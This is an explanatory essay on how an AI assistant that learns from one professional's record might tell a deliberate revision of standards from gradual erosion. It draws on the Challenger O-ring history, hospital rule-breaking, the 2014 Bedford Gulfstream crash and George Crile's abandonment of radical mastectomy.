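# Telling an expert's deliberate revision of standards from their gradual erosion

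## One expert's changed practice and two ways to read it

An AI agent can learn to do a job the way a particular professional does it by studying what that person accepts, rejects and corrects. When the professional's practice later changes, they may have improved their methods or let their standards slip, perhaps without noticing. An agent that sees only the finished work may struggle to tell which.

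Suppose a magazine editor has for years checked every quotation in an article against the interview recording before approving it for print. Her AI assistant has learned the habit and lines up the audio clips for her. In spring she begins to leave some clips unopened, and by autumn she opens none. She has not mentioned the change, and the assistant's log would look the same under either of two explanations. She may have found that the machine transcripts her reporters now use are accurate, and now spends the time saved on the structure of the piece, where she catches more mistakes. Or deadlines may have tightened, she skipped the clips one week, nobody complained, and the check dropped out of her routine without her ever concluding that quotations could go unchecked.

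The assistant has three options. It can *follow* the change by no longer preparing clips or checking quotations in the work it does for her. It can *flag* the change by telling her that she no longer opens the clips and asking whether she meant to stop. Or it can *hold* the earlier standard and keep checking quotations itself. The right choice depends largely on why she stopped, which the assistant can't learn from a list of unopened clips.

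### Terms

A *standard*, written or unwritten, is what a practitioner requires of a piece of work before accepting it as properly done. The *record* is what can be observed of one practitioner's work over time, such as logs, decisions, grades and edits. The agent learns from the record, so it can only infer the standard from practice. That inference can be wrong, because people can fall short of a standard they still hold.

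*Drift* is any change of practice or judgment over time, for better or worse. Safety researchers mostly use the word for decline. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind* (Wiig, Calderwood and O'Hara, 2024), an opinion paper about hospitals, uses it for movement towards the edge of acceptable performance. A *revision* is a change of standard that the practitioner has good reason to make, based on evidence, experience or changed aims. *Erosion* is a lowering of practice that results from convenience, pressure, habit or inattention and has no good reason behind it.

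### Whether she meant it and whether she was right

Whether the editor's change was deliberate and whether it was justified are separate questions that are easy to confuse. The answer to one doesn't settle the other, so there are four possible cases, and the same clips could have gone unopened in any of them.

If she compared fifty transcripts with their recordings, found the error rate negligible, and decided to stop checking, the change was deliberate and justified. It would be deliberate but unjustified if she knew the transcripts garbled quotations and still believed a careful editor would check them, but cut corners to be home by six.

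She may instead have changed her practice without deciding to. Over hundreds of articles, she may have learned to spot, just by reading, quotations that sound too tidy for speech, which she checks with the reporter. She opens the clips less and less because she no longer learns anything new from them. She could not say when this began and has never put the skill into words, but checking her work against the recordings would show that she catches the misquotations. This is unspoken learning, and it justifies the change even though she never decided on it. In the remaining case, she skipped the clips in a busy week, then in an ordinary one, and would be surprised to see the log. She did not decide on this change either, and nothing supports it.

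Revision, as defined above, can be intended or unintended, and so can erosion. The fifty transcripts and the trained ear are both revision, while the early departures and the forgotten clips are both erosion. An agent that asked only whether she intended the change would get two of these four cases wrong, because it would accept the early departures, which were corner-cutting, and reject the trained ear, which was unspoken learning.

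"Good reason" refers to the evidence she had, and a run of good luck is weak evidence. A year without complaints is evidence that her quotations are accurate only if misquoted people usually complain. The best-documented history of experts who treated the absence of disaster as a reason comes from NASA, the American space agency.

### How NASA's engineers came to accept damage they had ruled out

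The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the years before the accident in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and found what she called *normalization of deviance*, the process by which people come to accept a departure from a standard as normal after it is repeated without visible harm. She told Columbia Magazine, for *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that she had expected a typical case of misconduct until documents in the National Archives changed her mind.

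The original standard was strict. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, in *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of its 1986 report, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the O-rings at all. Then in November 1981, after the second shuttle flight, inspectors found that gas had burned 0.053 inches into one of them. (The engineers' word for this was "erosion", which is unlucky for present purposes; "damage" will do.)

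Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, a summary of her study for people who fight wildfires, treats the first acceptance of damage as the critical decision. The group responsible for the boosters had expected no damage, but found some, analysed it, and judged it acceptable, partly because a second O-ring stood behind the first. That judgment became a precedent. When damage turned up again, the engineers asked something closer to "is this within what we have already flown with?" than "should there be any damage?". Each time they answered yes, the range of accepted cases grew, and they judged the next case against that range instead of the original standard.

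The way the evidence arrived made this easy for them. Several clean flights would follow a damaged one, so each fix seemed to have worked. In January 1985 a shuttle flew after three freezing nights on the pad and came back with the worst damage they had seen, but they thought such a cold spell unlikely to recur and did not hurry to collect temperature data. By mid-1985 damage was occurring on every flight. The engineers found this regularity reassuring because the joint was behaving as they predicted, though outsiders later found it incredible that launches continued. Vaughan writes that the decisions, each unremarkable on its own, had a "cumulative directionality" that the participants could see only in hindsight.

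The physicist Richard Feynman gives an example in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Presidential Commission's report. Damage on the cold flight of January 1985 had reached one-third of an O-ring's radius. In a test, a ring had to be cut a full radius deep before it failed, so officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that a safety factor is a margin beyond what a part is designed to bear, and the O-rings were not designed to be damaged at all. The officials had compared the damage with the point of failure when they should have compared it with the design. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

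Feynman found the same shift in the rules for certifying the shuttle's main engines, where the changes to the standard were written down. NASA had apparently begun with the aviation regulator's practice. To certify an engine for a given running time, two sample engines each had to run for twice that time without failure, and a cracked turbine blade counted as a failure. Later the rule applied to separate components instead of whole engines. After some blades cracked at 1,375 seconds, the limit for all such blades was set at 1,375 seconds, which removed the factor of two. Finally, some argued that a blade should count as failed only if it broke right through, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman granted that this argument might be correct, since regular inspection might catch cracks before they grew dangerous, but he objected that nobody knew how fast the cracks grew.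 If NASA had known, the same change could have been a deliberate revision of the standard.

Each step in NASA's change was deliberate. Engineers wrote analyses, reviewers signed them, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the loss of a second shuttle, found that officials had assessed the risks "one launch at a time" and that each decision seemed correct on its own. But no one ever decided to move from "no damage" to "damage on every flight". Judging whether a change was deliberate therefore means asking about the whole change as well as the latest step. An editor who could defend each skipped check might still be unable to defend skipping all of them.

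The sources disagree about blame. The Presidential Commission faulted managers who minimised the problem in briefings and reports. Vaughan concluded that the managers had followed every launch rule and that the disaster was a mistake, not misconduct, which she attributed to conformity. The Columbia board adopted her explanation and found the same pattern in NASA's response to the foam debris that destroyed the second shuttle, but she worked on the board's staff, so its agreement is not quite independent support. The sources largely agree that the standard itself moved. The Presidential Commission also reported that NASA and Thiokol responded to damage by raising the amount they considered acceptable.

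### Health professionals who know the rule and break it

NASA's engineers mostly believed they were meeting their standard. In *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery*, the medical ethicist John Banja (2010) applies Vaughan's term to people who often know they are breaking a rule. In one of his cases, nurses on a neonatal unit had to call a colleague to the drug cabinet to watch them discard leftover medicine and confirm it with her own password. The nurses were busy and resented the suspicion of theft, so they shared their passwords and each did both steps alone. In another case, operating-room staff had silenced the anaesthesia alarms indefinitely, possibly because the beeping annoyed them. An anaesthetist switched off a ventilator for an X-ray and failed to restart it, no alarm sounded, and the patient died.

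Three of the seven factors Banja lists are justifications that practitioners offer for themselves. They say that the rule is stupid and inefficient and was written by someone who has never worked on a ward, that breaking it is good for the patient, or that it is meant for other people. A nurse who would never steal drugs, for example, sees no point in proving it. The other four factors are conditions that let the practice spread. Staff may not know a rule or its purpose, new technology disrupts old routines, colleagues are afraid to speak up, and managers soften bad news when they report it to their superiors. Newcomers learn the deviation from senior people, and with enough repetition everyone comes to regard it as routine. So one change can pass from one of the four cases to another, as people who knowingly cut corners come to do it out of habit and those who arrive later don't know they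 are breaking a rule.

Banja collected cases, several of which clinicians told him privately, so his material is better evidence of how people justify themselves than of how often they are wrong. Some of the justifications could be sound. He describes a phlebotomist who tore the fingertip off her glove before drawing blood from newborns, against infection rules, because she could not feel the vein through latex and did not want to stick the babies repeatedly. She may well have been right about the vein. But before calling her practice a revision, we would need to know how many extra needle sticks the glove caused and how many infections it prevented. We can't learn either figure from her sincerity or her supervisor's disapproval. Banja himself advises hospitals to ask whether a rule that most staff ignore is really necessary, and whether a reasonable person in the same position might have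 broken it.

### From an organisation to one person

Vaughan would probably object to applying her findings directly to individuals. In *System Effects*, a later chapter comparing the two shuttle accidents, she argues against the "easy focus on individual failure" and attributes much of the cause to conditions that a lone editor does not face. One is what she calls structural secrecy: each layer of a hierarchy depends on the layer below for its information, so senior reviewers end up ratifying judgments they cannot test. Another is a culture of production that budgets and political bargains had imposed from outside. An editor has deadlines, but she does not answer to Congress or train junior staff who would pick up her lapses.

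The sequence of precedent and comparison does seem to carry over to individuals. It needs only someone who makes similar decisions repeatedly, usually gets away with them, and judges the next by the last. The pilots in the Bedford accident suggest that two people are enough. Banja's three justifications carry over too, since a person can offer them to herself. The individual case is harder to read in one respect. Vaughan and Feynman could reconstruct NASA's slide from review documents that set out the argument for accepting each risk, but an editor who stops opening audio clips writes no such document. She also has no review board. Wiig and colleagues assert, without testing it, that neither individuals nor organisations can know how near they are to the limit without continued, systematic assessment of their performance.

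Vaughan also describes newcomers who take over a job and accept the current practice without question, or who object at first and give way once they learn the local reasoning. An AI assistant trained on the editor's last six months of work is in a similar position. If it has only that recent record, it has no earlier standard to compare the current practice with.

### Two ways for the agent to be wrong

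Suppose the editor's standards have slipped and the assistant follows her recent practice. It has then learned the lapse as if it were her preference, and will let unchecked quotations through in every article it handles. Because its work joins the record, the following year's record will contain more apparent evidence of that preference than she would have produced alone.

Suppose instead that she had good reason to stop, and the assistant keeps applying the old check. It then overrides a real revision. It delays articles for a check she has replaced with something better, and does work in her name to a standard she has given up. The editor with the trained ear is especially likely to face this error, because she has no memo or test to point to and may not be able to explain what she does instead.

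Flagging seems to avoid both errors, but people in comparable positions find it hard. Dixon-Woods, Aveling and colleagues (2022), in *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, analysed 165 interviews with staff at three hospitals and found that people generally raised faulty systems more readily than the conduct of a particular colleague. Some stayed silent out of fear. Others doubted that they knew enough to judge. One staff member, who had never inserted a chest drain, said nothing while a doctor inserted one into a patient in excruciating pain. An AI assistant has no career to protect, but it may well doubt that it knows enough to judge. It also has to rely on the answer it gets, and an editor who is cutting corners can reply, as Banja's nurses might have, that the rule was a waste of time.

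## Pilots who stopped checking their flight controls

In 2014, a business jet crashed at Bedford, Massachusetts. The aircraft had recorded nine months of its two pilots' flying, during which they had hardly ever completed a check that its manual required before takeoff. The recordings therefore contain almost no evidence of an earlier standard.

### The accident

On the evening of 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV carrying two pilots, a flight attendant and four passengers began its takeoff from Bedford for Atlantic City. The crew had left the gust lock on, according to *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents. The gust lock is a set of hooks that hold the rudder, elevators and ailerons still on a parked aircraft so that the wind can't damage them. With the hooks engaged,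 a pilot cannot raise the nose to take off.

The crew left out two steps in the manual that could have prevented this. Under the manual, pilots should release the lock before starting the engines. After starting them, they should do a flight control check, moving each control as far as it will go in both directions to confirm that it moves freely and correctly. The cockpit voice recorder picked up no mention of any checklist in the roughly eleven minutes before the aircraft reached the runway.

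A further defence also failed. A mechanical link between the gust lock and the throttles should have stopped the throttle levers at 6 degrees, far too little for takeoff, but when investigators tested nine other G-IVs, the levers went three to four times as far. At Bedford the pilot flying felt the levers stop short, engaged the automatic throttle and carried on. He found that the controls would not move only when he tried to lift off, and he said "lock is on" seven times. The crew could still have stopped on the pavement if they had acted within about eleven seconds of his first saying it, but they took ten seconds to brake and another four to reduce power. The aircraft ran through a fence into a ravine. The impact was survivable, but fire broke out immediately and all seven people on board died.

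### What an agent would have learned from the recorder

The aircraft also carried a recorder that saved flight data to a removable card. The card held data from 176 takeoffs by the same two pilots, beginning on 31 August 2013 and ending with the accident. Investigators called a check complete if the rudder, elevators and ailerons had all moved from stop to stop, and partial if only one or two of them had. Of the 175 earlier takeoffs, the crew made a complete check before 2, a partial check before 16 and no check before the other 157.

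An AI agent that had learned the crew's way of working from those 175 takeoffs alone would have concluded that these pilots do not check their flight controls. It could have predicted "no check" every time and been right nine times in ten, and the 18 exceptions would have looked like noise. If asked to flag departures from the crew's normal practice, it would have flagged the two flights on which they did the check properly and found nothing unusual on the night of the accident.

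Looking for a change over time would not have helped much. The card records only two complete checks, so it can't contain a period of compliance longer than two flights. If the crew's standard did erode, it eroded before the recording began. An agent told to keep to the crew's earlier standard could not have found one, because the oldest practice on record already omitted the check.

The investigators could see the omission because they had the manufacturer's manual. The recorder stores the positions of the control surfaces, so a reader can notice a missing check only by knowing that a stop-to-stop movement should appear between engine start and takeoff. The company's operations manual would also have served as a reference, since it required pilots to complete all checklists and warned that wilful disregard of procedures could get them fired. With either document, an agent could have found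 the omission within a few flights. The NTSB describes this kind of analysis as relatively simple, but the company had no programme for it, and the chief pilot, who was responsible for making sure that pilots followed procedure, was one of the two pilots involved.

A manual is only a rough reference for identifying erosion, though. The NTSB cites audits of more than 20,000 airline flights between 1996 and 2013, in which crews intentionally departed from procedure at least once on 49% of flights. An agent that treated every departure as erosion would flag about half of those flights, and some of the crews may have had good reasons. Investigators could use the manual to establish that the Bedford crew's practice differed from what Gulfstream required, but to find out why, they had to look at what the pilots knew and had told other people.

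### "Intentional, habitual noncompliance"

The NTSB concluded that the omission showed "intentional, habitual noncompliance" with standard procedures. The counts establish the habit, but the evidence of intention is less direct, since people can regularly drop a step without deciding to, as the editor did in the case of the forgotten clips. Investigators inferred a decision from how consistently the pilots omitted the check. They thought the pilots had probably "decided to skip the check at some point in the past", but did not know whether either of them consciously skipped it on the last flight.

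Their training makes the inference stronger. In September 2013, within three weeks of the first takeoff on the card, both pilots passed refresher courses that each included twelve hours in a flight simulator. Robert Sumwalt, a member of the board, wrote in a statement attached to the report that nobody could have passed while omitting the checks. He asked why the crew had acted one way when someone was testing them and another way in service. The claim that they did the checks in the simulator is an inference from what the course required, and the report cites no recording of the sessions. Albright (2015), a Gulfstream pilot who has instructed and evaluated professional crews for three decades, also believes that these two could behave as expected in training. But he adds that some instructors are less strict with private operators, and that training companies are wary of failing a paying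 customer. The pilots almost certainly knew about the check and probably performed it in the simulator.

Only one witness had seen either pilot do a complete control check in the aircraft. This witness, a contract pilot, had flown with the junior pilot two or three times several years earlier and remembered a complete check before every flight. The junior pilot may still have been working to the standard in those years, which the card doesn't cover, or he may have taken more care because a stranger was sitting next to him.

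The company last used a contract pilot in May 2013, and in 2014 the two men flew together on every flight until the accident. The NTSB suspects that this made it easier for their practice to slip. Pilots at a large airline keep meeting new partners, so they have to follow the standard way of working in order to fly together. Two pilots who always fly together can both depart from it without either noticing anything odd about the other.

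Outside auditors had noticed nothing odd either. The company volunteered for audits against an industry code of practice and passed in 2010 and again, at a higher level, in 2012. The second auditor wrote that "best practices are consistently employed in all facets of the program". He had not watched a flight, because the company had none scheduled during his visit. The audit relied on the pilots' annual simulator tests to assess whether they used checklists properly, so on this point it added little evidence beyond the training course they had passed. The NTSB concedes that an auditor in the cockpit might not have discovered the extent of the habit.

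The report mentions no note, amendment to the company manual or conversation in which either pilot gave a reason for stopping the checks. Both were dead, and they had no recent colleagues for investigators to interview. The NTSB admits to having "little hard evidence" and turns to research on checklists instead. Crews who repeat a check for years without finding a problem may come to think it unimportant and put their effort elsewhere. Vaughan described a similar sequence at NASA, but the shuttle engineers had damaged O-rings to explain, while the pilots saw no sign of trouble.

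Even if the pilots skipped the check knowingly, as the nurses did when they shared passwords, skipping it was a revision of their standards only if they had good reason to believe that a takeoff without it was properly prepared.

The pilots could reasonably have asked whether the check was still worth doing. The gust lock handle is red and sits next to the flap lever, which pilots set before every takeoff. The lock's link to the throttles should have prevented a takeoff with the lock on. Albright points out that Gulfstreams had used this lock, or a very similar one, for about half a century without an accident of this kind.

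But the pilots could have found weaknesses in the case for skipping the check without hindsight. The check takes a crew very little effort, and it can reveal problems unrelated to the gust lock, such as a control that is jammed or moves the wrong way. The half-century of safety is also poor evidence for skipping the check if most crews were doing it. Albright credits the procedures with preventing such accidents over millions of takeoffs. Nobody had tested the gust lock's link to the throttles when the G-IV was certified. Gulfstream had reviewed engineering drawings to show that the link complied, and the regulator had accepted that. If the pilots had put their argument to the manufacturer, someone might have asked whether the link worked.

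On the available evidence, this was erosion, though the pilots may have started by knowingly cutting corners and made it a habit over their years together.

### How much 175 safe takeoffs proved

The pilots had skipped the check again and again and nothing had happened. That was very weak evidence that skipping it was safe, though it would have seemed to support them. Skipping the check does harm only when something is wrong with the controls. Investigators found that on each of the 175 earlier takeoffs the elevators began to move normally as the aircraft gathered speed, so the lock was off every time. The accident was the first case on the card in which a crew left the lock on and also skipped the check.

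What the earlier flights do provide is some evidence of how often this crew began a takeoff with the lock on. Let the chance of that on any one flight be *p*, and assume that one flight doesn't affect the next. The probability of *n* flights in a row without it is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is one in a hundred, the probability of 175 clean takeoffs is about 17%, so a run that long would be some evidence that the crew was more careful than that. The probability is 84% if *p* is one in a thousand, and 98% if it is one in ten thousand. A crew with either of these lower values of *p* would usually have the same spotless record as a crew that never forgot the lock.

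Someone might start out thinking it equally likely that the crew never forgets to release the lock and that it forgets once in a thousand flights. After 175 takeoffs on which the crew remembered, that person's confidence that it never forgets should rise from 50% to 54%.

To rule out, with the usual 95% confidence, that one takeoff in a thousand would start with the controls locked, the crew would have needed about 3,000 takeoffs without that error. At roughly 230 takeoffs a year, that would have taken thirteen years. The crew had flown this aircraft for seven, and the aircraft had made only 2,745 flights in total. Even one in a thousand is a terrible rate for an error that can destroy an aircraft, because this crew would have made it about once every four years.

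An agent that became more confident in a practice after each uneventful repetition would be making the pilots' mistake. Records from many crews are more informative, because events that one crew may never see happen regularly across a whole industry. The NTSB's *Flight Control Locks* (2015), a safety alert for pilots, lists four accidents within about two years, including this one, in which someone tried to take off with a control lock in place. The other three involved light aircraft.

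### What anonymous data could show about other crews

The NTSB could find no figures on how often business pilots did the control check, so it asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a trade body, to collect some. The NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft from 2013 to 2015. Crews made only a partial check before 15.62% of the flights and no valid check before 2.03%, a total of 17.66% allowing for rounding.

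By this measure the Bedford crew was extreme, because it made no check before 90% of its recorded takeoffs. But crews across the industry probably skip the check more often than those in the sample, who worked for operators that monitor their flight data. The NBAA estimates that only one per cent of business operators do so, and crews who know that somebody may look at the data have more reason to do the check.

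The figures also count flights rather than pilots, so they don't establish how many pilots made a habit of neglecting the check. Werfelman (2016), in *Bad Habits*, an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, reports the study under a line that describes nearly one-fifth of pilots as "habitually" neglecting it. The total would be about the same if every crew fell short on one flight in six, or if one crew in six fell short every time and the others never did. Occasional lapses would explain the first pattern. The second would mean that some crews had settled into a different practice, as the Bedford pilots had, and one would want to know what each crew thought it was doing.

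The study used data with the identifying details removed, so nobody could ask the pilots why they had skipped or shortened the check. The magazine Flying gives this as the main reason the causes remain unknown, but notes that anonymity is crucial to getting operators to take part. A few crews may have done only a partial check because they misunderstood what was required, since the NBAA found that manufacturers describe the check differently from one model to another. A crew that had carefully decided on a shorter check would have produced the same data as one that had grown lazy.

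The accident gave all such crews new evidence that the check mattered, so their responses could have helped tell them apart. The share of flights with no check at all averaged 2.80% before the accident and 1.47% after the NTSB published its preliminary findings. The NBAA suggests this fall may have been a reaction to the news, but the highest monthly figure, 6.29%, came in January 2013, at the very start of the data, so some of the fall may have come before the crash. By the end of 2015 the rate had risen again to 2.03%. The rate of partial checks did not change significantly. Overall noncompliance was 17.66% up to the final accident report and 17.58% in the three months after it. Some of those crews may have read about Bedford, reconsidered their shorter check and found good reason to keep it, but names had been removed from the data, so no one could find them and ask.

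## A surgeon who gave up radical mastectomy

George Crile Jr., a surgeon at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio, explained his change of practice in print for more than twenty years, whereas the Bedford pilots left no explanation for skipping their checks. In 1955 he largely stopped performing radical mastectomy, then the accepted operation for breast cancer in the United States, and began doing smaller operations. Two large randomised trials later found that women lived about as long after less surgery, but the trials did not begin until the 1970s. Whether Crile had good reason to change depends on what he and his critics could have known in the 1950s.

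### From radical to simple mastectomy

In a radical mastectomy, the surgeon removes the whole breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. The American surgeon William Halsted developed the operation at the end of the nineteenth century, when women were coming to doctors with tumours up to five inches across, according to *Entrenched practices and other biases*, an article on why outdated treatments persist. Doctors had come to believe that breast cancer began as a local disease and spread outwards through the armpit, so they expected a wide enough operation, done early enough, to remove all of it. The operation could leave a woman disfigured, with an arm that was swollen or hard to move.

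Crile learned a version of this operation from Thomas Jones, the clinic's leading cancer surgeon. Crile's father, one of the clinic's founders, thought Halsted's operation absurd and did a smaller one in half an hour. In a 1977 lecture, *Changing attitudes toward the treatment of cancer*, Crile attributes his decision to follow Jones instead to a young man's low opinion of his father. Until 1955 he operated as Jones did, and often also removed lymph nodes from inside the chest wall.

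By then he was doing about half of the clinic's breast surgery. In January 1955 he switched mainly to simple mastectomy, in which the surgeon removes the breast but leaves the muscles and the armpit nodes. He usually chose it for women whose nodes felt normal, and he did not follow it with radiation. If the nodes later became enlarged, he would remove them. His colleagues continued with radical mastectomy at first, but most had followed him within about three years. Crile (1971), in *Treatment of cancer of the breast*, counts 401 women with operable early cancers at the clinic from 1957 to 1964. Only 4 had a radical mastectomy. Another 179 had a "modified" operation that removed the nodes but spared the muscles, and 218 had either a simple mastectomy or an operation that removed only the tumour and some surrounding tissue.

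Later accounts simplify the change. In 1977 Crile recalled deciding to give up radical mastectomy entirely, but in July 1956 he still recommended it for some women with enlarged nodes. *Crile, George, Jr*, a biographical entry from Case Western Reserve University, credits him with showing the value of removing the lump and giving radiation, which is close to modern practice, but his own papers mostly describe simple mastectomy without radiation.

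### What his operating list would have looked like

An agent with access only to Crile's operating list would have seen that he had stopped removing muscles and nodes. His papers give no operating times, but leaving out the armpit dissection presumably saved time. *George Crile Jr, MD (1907-1992)*, an obituary by two Cleveland Clinic colleagues (Hermann and Proudfit, 1992), attributes his huge practice partly to the speed with which he saw patients. A suspicious observer could easily have concluded that he was cutting corners to save time.

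Under the prevailing theory, the omission looked dangerous as well as convenient. Doctors knew that about 30% of women whose nodes felt normal had cancer in them. From the list, Crile would have seemed to be leaving cancer behind in almost a third of these patients. (He later reported that he could cut the figure to 8% by feeling the nodes through the incision before deciding.) Cancer left in the nodes might take years to kill, so his patients' good health a year or two after surgery would not have shown that the omission was safe.

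The list would also have shown the rest of the department drifting the same way. Banja describes hospital staff picking up bad habits from senior people, which could apply here because Crile became head of general surgery in 1956. Crile's own explanation is that his colleagues saw his patients at follow-up visits and read the new papers on simpler treatment. Either process would have produced the same sequence of operations.

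### The case he made before he had results

Crile set out his reasons in July 1956, eighteen months after the change, which was too soon for any patient treated under the new policy to have reached the five-year mark. In *Cancer of the Breast* (1956), he argued that nobody had shown that women lived longer after radical than after simple mastectomy. Since the radical operation could disfigure and disable, he thought surgeons should find out whether they needed to use it routinely.

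He relied most on Robert McWhirter, who had followed all the breast cancers in a population of more than a million around Edinburgh. In one five-year period most of the operable patients had radical mastectomy with radiation. In the next, most had simple mastectomy with radiation, and survival at five and ten years was more than 10 per cent higher. McWhirter counted everyone in each period, whatever treatment they had, so that surgeons could not improve the figures by choosing easier patients. But he was comparing different years, and anything else that improved in between, such as earlier diagnosis, would have made the smaller operation look better. Crile acknowledged that a reviewer had gone through McWhirter's material and rejected his conclusions.

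The other studies had different weaknesses. At St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, Geoffrey Keynes almost never did a radical mastectomy, and his patients outlived those of colleagues who did. The patients were treated at the same hospital in the same period, but Keynes's may have differed from his colleagues' in other ways. A report from Vanderbilt University is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because the women who had simple mastectomies there were old or frail or had advanced cancer. They should have done worse, yet among women at the same stage, survival was about the same after either operation.

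Crile also offered a biological argument. A Swedish researcher had found cancer cells in the blood draining from 59% of 107 operable tumours of various kinds. If cancer has often reached the bloodstream before the operation, then removing more tissue around the breast will often fail to remove all of it. Crile also suggested that the nodes might act as a barrier to the disease, as they do in an infection, and that removing them might help it spread.

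He had a good case that the benefit of radical mastectomy was unproven, but a much weaker one for the claim in his opening paragraph that there was "mounting evidence" that simple mastectomy gave *better* results. He was more careful in his closing summary, where he concluded that there was no basis for advocating any single type of operation.

On the evidence available in 1956, the change was probably already a revision, though a risky one. The standard operation clearly harmed patients, and its advantage was unproven. But Crile could not rule out that the advantage was real, in which case more patients would die with the smaller operation.

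### What his own results could show

Crile published early results in 1961, in *Simplified Treatment of Cancer of the Breast*, and described them as the results of "a clinical study". By 1971 he had followed the 1955–1957 patients for at least ten years. Survival was higher after the simple operation than after the radical one, and the gap was wider at ten years than at five.

The comparison favoured the simple operation from the start, because Crile had mostly given it to women whose nodes felt normal, and they could expect to live longer whatever he did. The groups were also small. The clinic treated 465 women with operable early cancers from 1955 to 1964, so the three years of comparison probably covered about 140, or 70 in each group. If about 70% of each group would survive five years whichever operation they had, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 15 percentage points in either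 direction, so a real loss of five or ten points would have been very hard to see. Crile himself said that he had not randomised the patients and that the numbers were too small to carry much statistical weight.

Crile could have designed a better test. He and his colleagues had let each surgeon keep to his own operation, and the experiment broke down when the surgeons doing radical mastectomies lost faith in them. *The Veronesi quadrantectomy* opens with the Italian surgeon Umberto Veronesi's recollection that an audience took him for "a crazy physician" when he proposed comparing Halsted's operation with one that conserved most of the breast. He later ran the comparison as a clinical trial and found no difference in survival.

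### The randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides which treatment each patient gets, so surgeons can't steer healthier women towards one treatment. The National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project (NSABP), a research group led by the surgeon Bernard Fisher, ran two such trials. The first, B-04, began in 1971 and compared radical mastectomy with total mastectomy, another name for the simple operation. Fisher and colleagues (2002) report its results in *Twenty-five-year follow-up of a randomized trial comparing radical mastectomy, total mastectomy*. The second, B-06, began in 1976 and compared total mastectomy with lumpectomy, in which the surgeon removes the tumour and leaves the breast. It covered tumours of up to 4 centimetres, according to Santiago's *Twenty year follow up of a randomized trial comparing total mastectomy lumpectomy* (2002). *Twenty-year follow-up of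 a randomized trial comparing total mastectomy, lumpectomy, and lumpectomy* (2002), by Fisher, Anderson, Bryant and colleagues, reports its long-term results.

The table gives the hazard ratio for death in each comparison. A ratio of 1 means women died at the same rate after both treatments, and a ratio above 1 means they died at a higher rate after the smaller one.

| Trial and patients | Smaller treatment | Compared with | Hazard ratio for death (95% confidence interval) |
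|---|---|---|---|
| B-04, 1,079 women whose nodes felt normal | Total mastectomy, with nodes removed only if cancer appeared in them later | Radical mastectomy | 1.03 (0.87 to 1.23) |
| B-04, same women | Total mastectomy and radiation | Radical mastectomy | 1.08 (0.91 to 1.28) |
| B-04, 586 women with enlarged nodes | Total mastectomy and radiation | Radical mastectomy | 1.06 (0.89 to 1.27) |
| B-06, 1,851 women | Lumpectomy alone | Total mastectomy | 1.05 (0.90 to 1.23) |
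| B-06, same women | Lumpectomy and radiation | Total mastectomy | 0.97 (0.83 to 1.14) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The comparison in the first row is closest to what Crile began doing in 1955, since those surgeons also left the nodes alone until there was a reason to remove them. Around 40% of the women who had radical mastectomies turned out to have cancer in their nodes, according to *Progress in Local Treatment of Breast Cancer*, a review of the field. Because the women were assigned to groups at random, about the same share of those who kept their nodes must have had cancer there too. Only about 18% of the women who kept their nodes later needed them removed. Surgeons had left cancer behind, as Crile's list would have suggested, but the women in that group did not die measurably sooner.

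The trials did not support everything Crile had said. He had suggested in 1956 that women lived longer after the smaller operation, but in the trials they did not. Fisher and colleagues also could not rule out a difference of a few percentage points between the two operations in B-04. In B-06, cancer came back in the same breast in 39.2% of the women who had lumpectomy alone, against 14.3% of those who also had radiation. Crile had often removed small tumours without radiation and had reported no recurrences in the remaining breast tissue. His patients differed from those in B-06, since most had small tumours near the edge of the breast, but his experience was still a poor guide to what would happen to women in general.

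Nobody could have used any of this to judge him in 1955. Even five-year results would have come too early to be conclusive. *Mastectomy survival not enhanced by choosing radiation therapy over radical surgery*, AuntMinnie's radiology news report on B-04, quotes Fisher and colleagues on the many recurrences and deaths that came after the five-year mark, which doctors had treated as a sign of cure. Crile's reasons in 1956 would have been just as good or bad if the trials had found more deaths after simple mastectomy.

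### Surgeons who were just as open and turned out to be wrong

Much of what set Crile apart from the Bedford pilots was visible long before the trials reported. He gave his reasons, published his outcomes, faced critics and argued that patients should know the facts. This openness made his change easier to examine, though he could still have been wrong.

Jerome Urban, a cancer surgeon in New York, also departed from the standard operation, but by removing more tissue. In 1952 he and a colleague published what they called a new procedure, a radical mastectomy extended to the nodes inside the chest wall. *Surgery for Breast Cancer*, an American government case study, describes the aim as stopping the cancer from spreading by removing every route by which lymph drains from the breast. In the early 1950s this reason was at least as respectable as any of Crile's, because it followed from the accepted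 theory. Urban promoted the larger operation until 1963, when ten-year survival rates convinced him that it worked no better than the ordinary radical mastectomy. A Scandinavian trial compared a similarly extended operation with simple mastectomy and radiation in 425 women. Crile's 1977 review, *Developments in the treatment of cancer of the breast*, reports that 42% of each group were free of recurrence after ten years.

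An agent that accepted any change with a published rationale would have followed both surgeons. If it had looked only at their operating lists, it might have trusted Urban more, since he was taking more trouble over each patient and Crile less. Even a sincere-sounding reason may not be the one a person acts on. Hermann and Proudfit remember that Crile loved debate, often said outrageous things to start an argument, and sometimes left people wondering what he really thought.

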